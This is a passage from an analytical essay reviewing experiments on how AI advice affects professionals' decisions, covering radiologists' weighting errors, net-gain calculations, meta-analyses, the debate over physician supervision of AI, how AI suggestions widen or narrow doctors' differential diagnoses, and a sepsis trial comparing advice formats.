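In both GPT-4 trials, the advice depended on what each physician typed. An experiment in radiology avoided this by showing the AI's output for each image directly. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. A radiologist saw the X-ray alone, with an AI system's probabilities for possible abnormalities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The radiologist then gave a probability for each abnormality and decided whether it needed follow-up. The researchers measured accuracy against the averaged judgement of five experienced chest radiologists, since many of these conditions have no definitive test.

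The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet access to its probabilities did not improve their average accuracy, even though their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's. Access to the clinical history, which the AI did not have, cut their average error by 4%. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the AI lacked, but giving them its output did not combine that information with the AI's greater accuracy in reading images.

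The average effect was roughly zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists did better with the AI when it gave a very low probability of an abnormality, and worse when it gave an intermediate one. They also did better with it when they had been unsure themselves, and worse when they had been confident that nothing was wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with two mistakes. Automation neglect means giving the AI's probability too little weight compared with one's own reading. Signal dependence neglect means treating the two as separate pieces of evidence, although both come largely from the same X-ray. They show mathematically that automation neglect alone would waste some of the benefit of AI assistance but could never make it harmful, whereas signal dependence neglect can.

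A radiologist can give an AI's estimate less weight than independent evidence would deserve and still be misled by it, as an invented example shows. Suppose one patient in five has an abnormality, which is odds of 1 to 4. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and raises her estimate to 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, so the shadow has multiplied the odds by four. The AI also displays 50%, based on the same shadow, so she should stay at 50%. If the AI's figure were independent evidence, she should multiply the odds by four again, to 4 to 1, or 80%. If she treats the figure as independent but gives it only half its proper weight, she multiplies the odds by two (the square root of four) and ends at 67%, which is worse than her estimate before she saw the AI's.

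Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore be poor advice on its own. They would need to trust it more when it is confident and learn to recognise when it is only repeating what they have already seen. The training they received before the experiment, which included data on the system's performance and 50 example cases, had not achieved this. Only 16% said afterwards that they thought the AI was inaccurate.

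A second experiment suggests a different reason for discounting. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), 1,501 lay people judged whether statements were true while seeing a probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They were right 73.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% if they had copied the AI. But they did worse than they would have by copying it when it was confident, and better when it was unsure. When it gave a probability of exactly 50%, they got 62% right.

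These participants gave about the right weight to the AI but too much to their own opinions. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. The radiologists' main weighting error, by contrast, was to underrate the AI. People who underrate a system may therefore need evidence of its accuracy, while those who overrate themselves may need evidence of their own mistakes. It is uncertain how far the finding about lay fact-checkers applies to doctors or judges.

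### The net gain

Whether a recommendation improves accuracy overall depends on how much people gain from right advice, how much they lose from wrong advice, and how often each occurs:

net gain = a(r − u1) − (1 − a)(u2 − w)

Here a is the AI's accuracy. The professionals' accuracy with the AI is r when its advice is right and w when it is wrong. Their unaided accuracy on those same two sets of cases is u1 and u2, respectively. The two unaided figures are separate because the cases an AI gets wrong are often harder for people too, as with the eardrum photographs in the previous section.

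As an invented example, suppose that r = 90%, u1 = 80%, u2 = 55% and w = 35%. Right advice then adds 10 points and wrong advice takes away 20. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the net gain is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points. If it is right 60% of the time, the net change is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 points. The gain is zero when the AI's accuracy, a, equals (u2 − w) / [(r − u1) + (u2 − w)], which here is 20/30, or about 67%.

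The same numbers give the score of the AI alone, which is simply a:

| AI alone | Professionals unaided | Professionals with the AI | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 68% | −2 |
| 70% | 72.5% | 73.5% | +1 |
| 80% | 75% | 79% | +4 |
| 95% | 78.8% | 87.3% | +8.5 |

Professionals using the AI are more accurate than both unaided professionals and the AI alone only when the AI's accuracy is between 67% and about 78%. Below that range, they would do better without it. As the AI's accuracy rises above that range, they gain more from using it but fall further behind the AI alone.

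The second boundary comes from comparing how often professionals correct the AI's errors, a share (1 − a)w of all cases, with how often they reject its right answers, a share a(1 − r). When the AI is 80% accurate, they correct 7 errors in every 100 cases and reject 8 right answers, so they end one percentage point below the AI. Rejecting only one right answer in ten is enough to cancel a fairly good record of catching mistakes.

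The formula counts every error equally, although missing a torn aorta is far worse than missing a strained muscle. The table also holds r and w fixed as the AI improves, but people tend to follow a system more once they learn it is good, which would probably raise r and lower w. The planted-error experiments rarely report all four accuracies, so they cannot fill in the formula for real professionals.

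### Errors on the hard cases

Whether an AI's advice helps depends on which cases it gets right, not just on its overall accuracy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system is right on 80% of cases and that these are the easy ones. Doctors already get 95% of them right unaided, and the advice raises this to 97%. On the other 20%, the hard cases where doctors most want help, they get 30% right unaided, and wrong advice lowers this to 15%. Their overall accuracy changes by 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 15 = −1.4 points, because the small gain on the easy cases doesn't make up for the loss on the hard ones.

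Now suppose the system is also right 80% of the time but fails on different cases from the doctors. On the cases the system gets right, the doctors get 60% right unaided and 85% with its advice. On the cases it gets wrong, they get 90% right unaided and 75% with its advice. The net gain is 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 15 = 17 percentage points. The two systems are equally accurate, so a hospital choosing between them would have to test them on the cases its own doctors get wrong.

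There is some evidence that language models are weaker at a stage where doctors may want help. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports a study in which Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues found that the models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but worse at drawing up the differential diagnosis. So a model that scores well once the test results are in may be a poorer guide when the doctor is still deciding which tests to order.

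### When the AI is much better than the person

As an AI improves, its advice helps professionals more, but their changes to its output do more harm. In the last row of the table above, the AI alone scores 95%, and professionals who use it score 87.3%. With w at 35%, they would have to accept right advice more than 98% of the time to match the AI.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026, in their fact-checking task. The best design still sent some statements to people, though far fewer than with GPT-4o, and was only negligibly more accurate than letting the model decide every statement. The estimate assumes that people respond to a given probability in the same way whichever model produces it.

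People can still add accuracy where they know something that the AI does not, as the radiologists did from the clinical history. One way to keep that benefit is to divide the cases between people and AI. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that most of their X-ray cases were best decided by the AI alone or by a radiologist who had not seen its output, and few by a radiologist who had. In an editorial reported by RSNA (2025), Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of that study, and the cardiologist Eric Topol also called for a clear separation of roles between AI systems and radiologists. The alternative is to change how the two work together, and one redesigned workflow did better than the unaided baseline, as the section on timing describes.

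### The average across studies

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, show that this pattern is common. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined over 100 studies, most of them on non-generative AI. On average, people working with AI scored 0.23 standard deviations (a measure of the spread of scores) below whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The combination did better than this baseline where people outperformed the AI, and worse where the AI outperformed people.

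Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with almost entirely new studies. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the analysis updates automatically as new work appears. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers. People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations above people alone, but 0.35 below the better of people alone and AI alone.

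The two analyses' findings about strong AI are compatible because they use different comparisons. The newer one compares assisted people with unaided people, and found that people gained most from AI that was better than they were. The older one compares assisted people with the best performer. In the table of invented numbers, as the AI improves, assisted professionals improve more on their unaided performance but fall further behind the AI.

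There are reasons to be cautious about the 0.35 shortfall. Only 54 of the experiments measured the AI alone, and without the eight most unusual ones the shortfall shrinks to 0.20. The benchmark is also demanding because it uses the higher of the person's and the AI's scores, and luck will have raised some of those scores. An organisation has to choose between the person and the AI before seeing the results. The experiments also cover tasks well beyond professional decisions, such as writing, and the researchers accepted only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to lag behind the newest models.

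There is less evidence on clinicians specifically. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten eligible studies up to June 2025. Two of them used combined scores for diagnosis and management, and the average gain from a language model was 4.9 points. But a new study's result would probably fall anywhere between a loss of 32 points and a gain of 41, so the average is almost no help in predicting what a particular hospital should expect. In studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians using the model did not always outperform it.

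### Should doctors supervise the AI?

These findings became the subject of a public dispute in August 2026. News reports said a paper in *JAMA*, the American Medical Association's journal, had found that AI outperformed doctors, and Landymore (2026), in *American Medical Association Fires Back Against Paper*, reported the association's objections in early September. Medical Economics describes the paper, "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best in Medical Care?", as a perspective essay, and it contains no new experiment.

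Ezekiel Emanuel, an oncologist and former White House adviser on health policy, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and the investor Vinod Khosla argue that AI is overtaking doctors at gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatments and managing some chronic diseases, according to Physicians Practice (2026). Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports that they also forecast that superior AI, working without a doctor, will probably be ready for some of these tasks by 2030, and warn that keeping a human in the loop may make care worse.

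The American Medical Association wants AI to remain a tool within physician-supervised care. TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* reports the objections of the association's chief executive, John Whyte, to Emanuel's essay. Whyte says that many of the studies the essay cites are simulations rather than blinded experiments, and that some do not support its argument. He also cites a February 2026 study, which found that most patients cannot communicate well enough with a language model to benefit from its knowledge. Emanuel replied that ChatGPT was less than four years old and that his forecast concerned the next four years. The physician Robert Wachter, whose book had prompted Emanuel to take up the question, agreed with the essay that people sometimes make the AI's results worse, but maintained that doctors are irreplaceable for tasks such as explaining a grave prognosis.

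Some critics pointed to the financial interest of Neal Khosla, who runs Curai Health, an online company that treats patients with AI and keeps a medical team for prescriptions and complicated cases. Prasad replied in *JAMA essay argues that AI will be better than docs* that most essays in the journal come from people who profit from what they recommend. He also considered it plausible that doctors who override an AI could worsen outcomes.

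The essay has good grounds to reject the assumption that a doctor's review always adds accuracy. The diagnosis trial, the X-ray experiment and both meta-analyses are evidence against it, and models have improved a great deal since GPT-4. Slashdot's *In Real-World Test, an AI Model Did Better Than ER Doctors* (2026) describes a study, published in *Science* in April 2026, in which an AI model diagnosed real emergency cases better than the two attending (fully trained) physicians who also judged them. However, that model worked from text alone, while a doctor must also look at and listen to the patient.

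Whyte's objection about simulations is reasonable, because a clinician has already selected the facts in a vignette, which makes an AI working alone look better than it would in real care. But much of the evidence about supervised AI also comes from simulations, so the objection doesn't show that supervision is better. To settle the dispute, researchers would need to compare AI alone with AI under a doctor's review in real care, starting from the patient's first complaint and counting harm as well as correct diagnoses.

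## Whether recommendations widen or narrow the options considered

The experiments described so far mostly tested whether people accept or reject an AI system's answer. A recommendation can also change which answers they consider. For example, a doctor who never thinks of a torn aorta will not diagnose one, however carefully she weighs a heart attack against a strained muscle.

### How options come to mind

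Physicians form one or very few hypotheses within seconds of meeting a patient, according to research summarised by Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022) in *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*. They then ask questions that bear on those hypotheses and interpret ambiguous answers in their light. Kourtidis and colleagues also cite evidence that family doctors may miss a cancer if they don't consider it early. Part of that link could reflect skill, since doctors who think of cancer early may also be better at recognising it later.

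AI advice can suggest a hypothesis that a professional had not thought of. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study, a Dutch doctor describes asking an LLM about a very ill 60-year-old woman whose condition the doctor could not explain. The LLM suggested a rare systemic disease, which turned out to be the right diagnosis. Doctors probably remember such successes better than suggestions that didn't help. But new suggestions do seem to be common. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewers judged that 94% of one LLM's responses in African clinics offered a new diagnostic insight.

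Advice can also narrow the options that professionals consider. Because doctors have limited time and attention, a suggested diagnosis may displace one they would otherwise have considered. The suggestion may also lead them to settle on a diagnosis too early, an error known as premature closure.

### Measuring the option set

The simplest measure is the number of options a person lists. Adding five far-fetched diagnoses makes a list longer but no better, so researchers also check whether the list includes the right answer. Top-10 accuracy is the share of cases in which the right answer appears among the first ten entries, and top-1 accuracy is the share in which it comes first. If people write a list before and after seeing advice, researchers can count how often people added the right answer and how often they dropped it.

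Overlap is the share of a person's options that also appear on the AI's list. Using overlap to measure the AI's influence requires a comparison group, because a competent doctor and a competent system will agree on many diagnoses even when neither has seen the other's list. Clinicians can also influence the AI. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) counts how many of a clinician's own diagnoses a model repeats after reading the clinician's reasoning.

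These measures describe one person's options. To measure variety across practitioners, researchers need several people to judge the same case. They can then count how often each pair chooses the same action, or calculate kappa, a statistic that corrects for the agreement expected by chance and equals 1 when two people always agree.

### A list before the first question

Researchers tried to widen doctors' first hypotheses with computers well before LLMs. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (2014), Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues criticised the usual diagnostic software, which makes suggestions only after the doctor has gathered information and typed it in. Doctors don't always know when they need help. In a trial of one such program, Isabel, junior doctors looked at its advice only about 2% of the time. By the time a doctor does ask, her first hypotheses have already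 shaped what she knows about the patient. Kostopoulou and colleagues proposed showing a list of possible diagnoses at the start, based only on the patient's record and the reason for the visit.

In one experiment, 297 family doctors in England each diagnosed nine simulated patients online while a researcher answered their questions by phone. In every case, an illness more common than the correct diagnosis could explain some of the symptoms. One group worked unaided. Another saw a list of possible diagnoses, 17 on average and in random order, before asking anything. The third group gave a diagnosis, then saw a list of the diagnoses that their questions had not yet ruled out, and could ask more or change their minds. Accuracy was 63% for the unaided doctors, 69% with the early list and 65% with the late one. Only the gain from the early list was statistically significant.

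Doctors had to read the early list, which always contained the right diagnosis and stayed on screen for at least 20 seconds. The benefit measured in the trial is therefore probably larger than doctors would get from software that sometimes omits the right diagnosis.

In *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system*, Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues (2017) then built the idea into a prototype and tested it in consultations with actors playing patients. Each of 34 family doctors saw six patients without the prototype and, on a later day, six others with it. The share of correct diagnoses rose from 49.5% to 58.3%. Consultations took about 14 minutes either way, and the doctors did not order significantly more tests with the prototype.

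The doctors also recorded the alternatives they were still considering. When a case counts as correct if the right diagnosis was either the main one or an alternative, accuracy rose from 58.8% in the first session to 67.6% in the second, the same gain as for the main diagnosis alone. In each session, the doctors listed the right diagnosis only as an alternative in 19 of 204 consultations. The early list therefore helped doctors put the right diagnosis first more often, but it did not increase how often they held it only as an alternative. Doctors used the prototype only in their second session, so practice could explain part of the improvement, although accuracy did not rise significantly within either session.

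Kourtidis and colleagues, from the same research group, ran three experiments to find out how early suggestions work. They expected a list of suggested diagnoses to make doctors less certain, so that they would look for more information and consider more alternatives, but it had no clear effect on any of the three. In the second experiment, doctors named 1.25 alternative diagnoses on average with a list and 1.32 without one.

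These doctors had to name a diagnosis before they saw the list, unlike those in the earlier trials. Most of them then found their own diagnosis on it. In the third experiment, Kourtidis and colleagues removed the likeliest diagnosis from the list and compared the results with those of the second:

| What doctors saw after naming the likeliest diagnosis | Share who later changed it |
|---|---|
| No list | 18.0% |
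| A list that included their diagnosis | 9.4% |
| A list that left their diagnosis out | 18.9% |

Kourtidis and colleagues suggest that doctors used the list to confirm what they already thought. That seems plausible, but the 9.4% is not clear evidence of bias, because the additional patient information was deliberately uninformative. Most doctors therefore had no good reason to change their minds, and finding a diagnosis on a list of suggestions is weak evidence in its favour. A list that left out the doctor's diagnosis did no better than no list. The best predictor of a narrow search was the doctor's confidence. More confident doctors asked for less information and named fewer alternatives.

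An independent group got a more favourable result. In *Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late*, Sibbald, Monteiro and colleagues (2021) tested Isabel on 190 medical students, residents and practising doctors in Canada. Each worked through 16 cases and could use the program either after hearing the patient's main complaint or after seeing all the information. They found that both early and late use increased the number of diagnoses considered and the chance of a correct one. The result for late use conflicts with the 2014 trial, which the section on timing discusses.

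LLMs make it easy to produce an early list of possible diagnoses, but there is little direct evidence on how doctors use one. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology study, suggests that LLM explanations may work best early, but relies on older research for this. Syfrah (2026) lists a completed trial with a more suitable design. Participants gave a differential diagnosis at four points between the patient's first complaint and the final test results, and half of them were given GPT-4o. The results could show whether the model widens the first list or only the last.

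### Adding to a doctor's own list

McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough experiment on how LLMs affect the options professionals consider, reported in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*. They built AMIE by training Google's PaLM 2 model further on medical material, and tested it on 302 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2013 and 2023. Twenty US specialists in internal medicine took part.

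Two clinicians with similar experience read each case, and each first listed three to ten possible diagnoses without help. Both could then revise their lists using search engines and medical references, and one of them, chosen at random, could also use AMIE. A specialist who had read the full report, including the final diagnosis, judged the lists without knowing who or what had produced them.

| | Clinicians unaided | With search | With AMIE | AMIE alone |
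|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median length of list | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Right diagnosis on the list | 33.6% | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Right diagnosis in first place | 15.9% | 24.3% | 25.2% | 29.2% |

Clinicians ranked the right diagnosis first about equally often with AMIE and with search, but they included it somewhere on their list more often with AMIE. This could matter a great deal to a patient whose doctor tests for several possibilities, but very little if the doctor acts only on the most likely one. Results differed in two studies described earlier. Family doctors who used Kostopoulou's prototype got the first diagnosis right more often, and physicians with GPT-4 did no better overall in a diagnosis trial that limited them to three options.

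A longer list can still lose the right diagnosis, so McDuff and colleagues counted how often it was added and how often it was dropped. With AMIE, the right diagnosis was added in 73 cases and dropped in 11, compared with 37 and 12 with search.

The two groups did not start level, so these counts need a correction. Working back from the final lists, I calculate that the right diagnosis was already on 94 of the 302 unaided lists in the AMIE group and 109 of the 302 in the search group. Clinicians with AMIE therefore had slightly more missing diagnoses to find. They found 35% of them (73 of 208), compared with 19% for search (37 of 193), so the difference in starting points explains little of AMIE's advantage. That advantage is 7 percentage points if one compares only the final lists and 12 if one compares how much the lists improved. The true benefit probably lies between the two.

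Clinicians dropped about one in nine of the correct diagnoses they had started with, whether they used AMIE or search. Some of this loss seems to come from revising a list at all, and AMIE did not make it worse. Clinicians also did not simply pad their lists, since the specialists rated the lists' appropriateness at 3.74 out of 5 unaided, 3.80 with search and 4.06 with AMIE.

*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) describes a similar balance for single diagnoses. With AI help, individual physicians corrected 35% to 47% of their wrong answers. They also abandoned some correct answers, but every attending physician gained overall.

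The design of the AMIE experiment made it more likely that AMIE's suggestions would widen the clinicians' lists and less likely that they would displace the clinicians' own ideas. The clinicians had already written down their diagnoses and could list up to ten. In interviews, they said they tended to anchor on their first list, which would help explain why they left out some correct diagnoses that AMIE could have given them. The same anchoring probably kept them from dropping diagnoses they had thought of themselves. A doctor who consults the AI first has no such list, and the experiment doesn't show how many diagnoses she would add to the AI's.

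AMIE's interface also suggested that clinicians begin by asking for the ten most likely diagnoses, with reasons. A different question may produce a narrower answer. *Green Shielding* (2026) reports that rewording questions more neutrally made models' lists more selective, closer to those of clinicians, who tend to favour a few leading hypotheses. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that models tended to "collapse prematurely onto single answers" in Arya Rao and colleagues' study of LLMs at successive stages of diagnosis. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning and web search, and newer models did better, so the best current systems may list alternatives more reliably.

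The cases were also diagnostic puzzles, and a broad list is most useful when the diagnosis is rare. For an ordinary cough, the sixth and seventh possibilities may only lead to unnecessary tests. McDuff and colleagues did not measure what the clinicians would have done next. They caution that the results don't show that doctors should use such a system for everyday cases.

### When there is room for only three

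Doctors usually investigate only about three possible diagnoses, according to *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021). In its experiment, 22 physicians at a Japanese university hospital had two minutes for each of 16 vignettes and could give up to three diagnoses. Half of the physicians also saw a list of ten diagnoses for each vignette from an AI system that predated LLMs. The lists contained the right diagnosis for only eight of the vignettes.

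Physicians who saw the AI's list wrote about as many diagnoses as those who did not (490 and 485 in total), but more of their diagnoses matched an entry on it (70.2% compared with 55.1%). They wrote 146 diagnoses that the AI had not listed, a third fewer than the 218 written by physicians without the list.

Displacement does no harm when a better idea replaces a poor one. However, matching increased about as much in the eight vignettes where the AI's list lacked the right answer. In those vignettes, 56% of the diagnoses written by physicians with the list were on it and therefore wrong. The AI had the most influence on the third diagnosis, whose overlap with the AI's list rose by 18.6 points, compared with 10.2 points for the first. Physicians seem to have held on to their leading hypothesis more firmly than to their alternatives.

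Most residents and attending physicians said they thought of their own diagnoses before checking the list, while most interns looked at the list first. The effect on attending physicians was under 10 points and not statistically significant. The experiment included only nine attending physicians, too few to establish that experience or the order of work protected them. Harada and colleagues also chose this outcome after the original trial finished.

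List length alone would not have shown these effects. Clinicians in the AMIE experiment could add the AI's ideas to their own, while those in Harada's had to drop an idea to include one from the AI. Most clinical work is probably closer to Harada's experiment, since a doctor with ten minutes cannot pursue eight diagnoses. The number of options in the advice may also matter, and the next section discusses a sepsis trial that used lists of options.

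### When a whole profession consults the same adviser

A tool that broadens each doctor's thinking could still make doctors think more alike. Suppose ten doctors read the same patient's record and each lists four possible diagnoses, two that all ten list and two that no one else lists. Together, they list 22 diagnoses. They then all consult the same AI system, which suggests three diagnoses that none of them had listed.

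| | Diagnoses per doctor | Different diagnoses across all ten | Overlap between any two doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 4 | 22 | 33% |
| Each doctor adds the AI's three | 7 | 25 | 56% |
| Each doctor replaces two of their own unusual diagnoses with the same two from the AI | 4 | 4 | 100% |

Overlap is the number of diagnoses two doctors share, divided by the number on their combined lists. In the second row, every list is longer and the lists are more alike. This is harmless, because nobody has dropped a diagnosis, and two doctors together now consider nine diagnoses for a patient instead of six. In the last row, each doctor's list is as long as before, but the second doctor no longer lists anything the first one missed.

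The same problem affects final decisions. Suppose two doctors each miss a disease in 30% of the patients who have it, and their mistakes are independent. Both will miss it in 9% of those patients. If both defer to a model that misses it in 20%, each doctor becomes more accurate, but both now miss it in 20% instead of 9%. A study that measured only individual doctors' accuracy would find the improvement but not the rise in cases that both miss.

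Using different models might not solve this. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) compared the choices of 12 LLMs and 25 physicians on 50 clinical cases. Pairs of models chose the same action in 60% to 92% of cases, and pairs of physicians in 38% to 82%. The models generally agreed with each other more than the physicians did. The physicians worked without the models, so the comparison does not show how much doctors' choices would converge if they did consult them.

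Some of the direct evidence on whether AI makes choices more alike comes from lay people. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect*, had GPT-4o choose between pairs of pages that 1,000 US Facebook users already followed. The model favoured popular pages, so its choices were less distinctive than random picks from the same pairs. Giving it information about the user reduced this effect, but its choices for each user then covered a narrower range of topics. The model can therefore preserve differences between people and still narrow each person's choices, which is the reverse of the pattern in the second row of the table above.

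In a second study, Matz and colleagues asked 348 online participants to choose films, books or podcasts from a catalogue of 150. Some saw the catalogue in random order and others in an order set by ChatGPT. The order made almost no difference to how popular or varied their choices were. When a ChatGPT agent with no information about the person made the choices, it picked far more popular items. A doctor who reads suggestions and then decides is closer to the participants who saw ChatGPT's ordering, although choosing a film has no right answer and people don't defer to an expert about which one they will enjoy.

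Choi (2026), in *AI Use Conditions and Perspective Diversity in Ethical Decision-Making*, asked 29 online participants, also lay people, whether a company should tell customers about a product defect. Those who had to use an AI system considered 2.30 kinds of perspective on average, such as legal or technical ones, compared with 0.87 among those who could not use it. The pilot was small, and Choi recruited each group separately instead of assigning people at random, so it is weak evidence that AI broadens an individual's reasoning. It is no evidence that AI makes people's conclusions more alike, because Choi deliberately chose a dilemma on which people would agree, and nearly everyone favoured telling customers with or without AI.

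Evidence on professionals is much thinner. Scientists may be one example. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) cites research on AI's effects on science, which include rising output and a narrowing range of topics. The available experiments on doctors did not measure whether AI widened or narrowed the options they considered. McDuff and colleagues had only one clinician use AMIE on each case, so they could not compare two lists written with its help. Harada and colleagues had 11 physicians use the same AI list on every vignette, but they reported how closely each physician matched the AI, not how closely the physicians matched one another. Since 70% of the diagnoses came from the same ten suggestions, the physicians' lists probably did become more alike. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* tested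 both physicians and LLMs, but it judged correctness by the main diagnosis alone and did not score the quality of the differential lists.

These experiments also cover only diagnosis. Child-protection workers and military planners choose among actions, and a system that gives them a single risk score may narrow the actions they consider without naming any. To measure this, researchers would have to ask people what else they had considered, because clinics, agencies and courts seldom record it.

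Some convergence among doctors would be welcome. In one study covered by *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), residents' agreement with an expert panel rose from a kappa of 0.7 to 0.8 after they used a decision tool. When the experts are right, this makes a patient's diagnosis depend less on which doctor is on duty. The case for variety is stronger when the right answer is unknown or depends on values, as when a patient decides how much risk to accept for a chance of longer life. If most doctors took their options from similar models, some patients might never hear of the option they would have chosen.

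## One recommendation, a list of options, or evidence for and against

After analysing a patient's data, a system can recommend one treatment, list a few to consider, warn against others, or set out the evidence and leave the choice to the doctor. Researchers have often expected the less prescriptive formats to be safer, because a doctor who has to choose between three options should think harder than one who can simply agree with "give fluids", and so be less likely to follow a wrong answer.

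Some earlier work supports this expectation. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024) cites a finding that prescriptive advice biased decisions more than descriptive evidence did, so its researchers gave physicians predictions of outcomes instead of treatment recommendations. However, the most detailed comparison of formats had the opposite result.

### Three formats for sepsis treatment

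Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Blood pressure often falls, and intensive-care doctors raise it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Excess fluid can collect in the lungs, and doctors may then have to remove it with diuretics. Guidelines leave much of this balance to doctors' judgement.

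Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, studied an AI system that recommends a treatment plan for the next four hours. The system finds the 100 past cases most similar to the patient's, calculates the in-hospital death rate after each of twelve plans, and recommends the plan with the lowest rate. Each plan combines one of four fluid choices (none, up to a litre, more than a litre, or diuretics) with one of three vasopressor choices (none, one or several). A likely weakness is that a low death rate may reflect the patients rather than the plan. For example, doctors tend to stop treatment in patients who are already recovering, and comparing patients with similar severity scores removes only part of this problem.

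The researchers first tested the system on the records of 6,928 patients who were not in its training data. They estimated how patients would have fared under its recommendations by giving more weight to the outcomes of patients whose doctors happened to do what it would have recommended. By this estimate, its recommendations scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors' actual decisions (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61), on a scale where leaving hospital alive earns 15 points and dying loses 15.

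The advantage disappeared in complex cases, where doctors most want help. Where the plausible treatments differed widely, the recommendations scored 1.43 points below the doctors' decisions, and where many kinds of test result were abnormal, they scored 2.98 points below. Neither shortfall is statistically significant, but in both groups the system did significantly worse, relative to the doctors, than in simpler cases. Severity alone doesn't seem to explain the drop, because the system kept most of its advantage among patients with the worst organ failure.

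For the main experiment, Sivaraman and colleagues wrote six vignettes based on real, complex cases and recruited 228 critical-care physicians in the United States, 92% of whom had at least five years' experience in intensive care. For each case, a physician chose one of 14 to 16 plans. Five specialists who had not seen the AI's output had already rated every plan from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help). A choice counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that case.

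The researchers randomly assigned each physician to see either the single plan with the lowest predicted risk of death, two or three low-risk options to consider, or one to three high-risk options to avoid. To provide a baseline, each physician also decided one randomly chosen case without the AI.

| | Optimal choices by physicians | Optimal choices if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
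| Unaided | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No format differed significantly from unaided work. The single recommendation came closest, with an odds ratio of 1.69 (above 1 means optimal choices were more likely). Its interval, 1.10 to 2.58, excludes 1, but its p-value, corrected for multiple comparisons, was 0.077, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The significant difference was between one recommendation and options to avoid, with an odds ratio of 2.08 (1.39 to 3.12).

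Even that contrast depends somewhat on the measure. In the preregistered analysis, which used all seven rating levels, the single recommendation only just beat the options to avoid (p = 0.049), and its odds ratio against unaided work fell to 1.22 (0.89 to 1.67). The trial is good evidence that less prescriptive formats don't protect physicians from poor advice in cases like these, but much weaker evidence that a single recommendation is better than none.

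The physicians' 56.3% is also far above the 31.8% they would have scored by always following the recommendation, which was optimal in only about two of the six cases. Their changes to the AI's output helped a great deal because they were stronger than the AI, whereas professionals' changes often made the result worse in the studies where the AI was much stronger. The list of options always included the single recommendation, so it gave physicians strictly more information, yet they did no better with it than unaided.

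### Advice adaptation

To look for an explanation, Sivaraman and colleagues examined where the physicians' choices fell on the grid. They called a plan "adjacent" if it matched the AI's plan on one decision and differed by one step on the other. For example, if the AI recommended a litre of fluid and no vasopressor, a litre of fluid and one vasopressor would be adjacent.

Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose exactly that plan 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians. This increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice, so some over-reliance remained. Overall, about 33% chose an adjacent plan, with or without a recommendation. When the advice was good, this share fell from 48.7% to 21.3%, which suggests that physicians moved from neighbouring plans to the recommended one. When the advice was poor, it rose from 25.5% to 38.8%. The rise was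 not significant by itself (p = 0.09), but the difference between the two changes was. With poor advice, adjacent plans were optimal far more often than plans further away.

The researchers call this advice adaptation, and they think it happens roughly as follows:

1. The physician reads the case and sees a recommendation that conflicts with her assessment.
2. She looks at the case again instead of simply accepting or dismissing the advice.
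3. She keeps the part that seems sound. This was usually the decision about fluid, on which the evidence leaves more room for disagreement.
4. She changes the other part, usually the vasopressors, and ends up next to the recommended plan.

In one vignette, about a 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection, physicians with the recommendation were 24 percentage points more likely than those without it to choose giving fluid first and starting a vasopressor only if the fluid failed. This conditional plan was not among the twelve the system could recommend.

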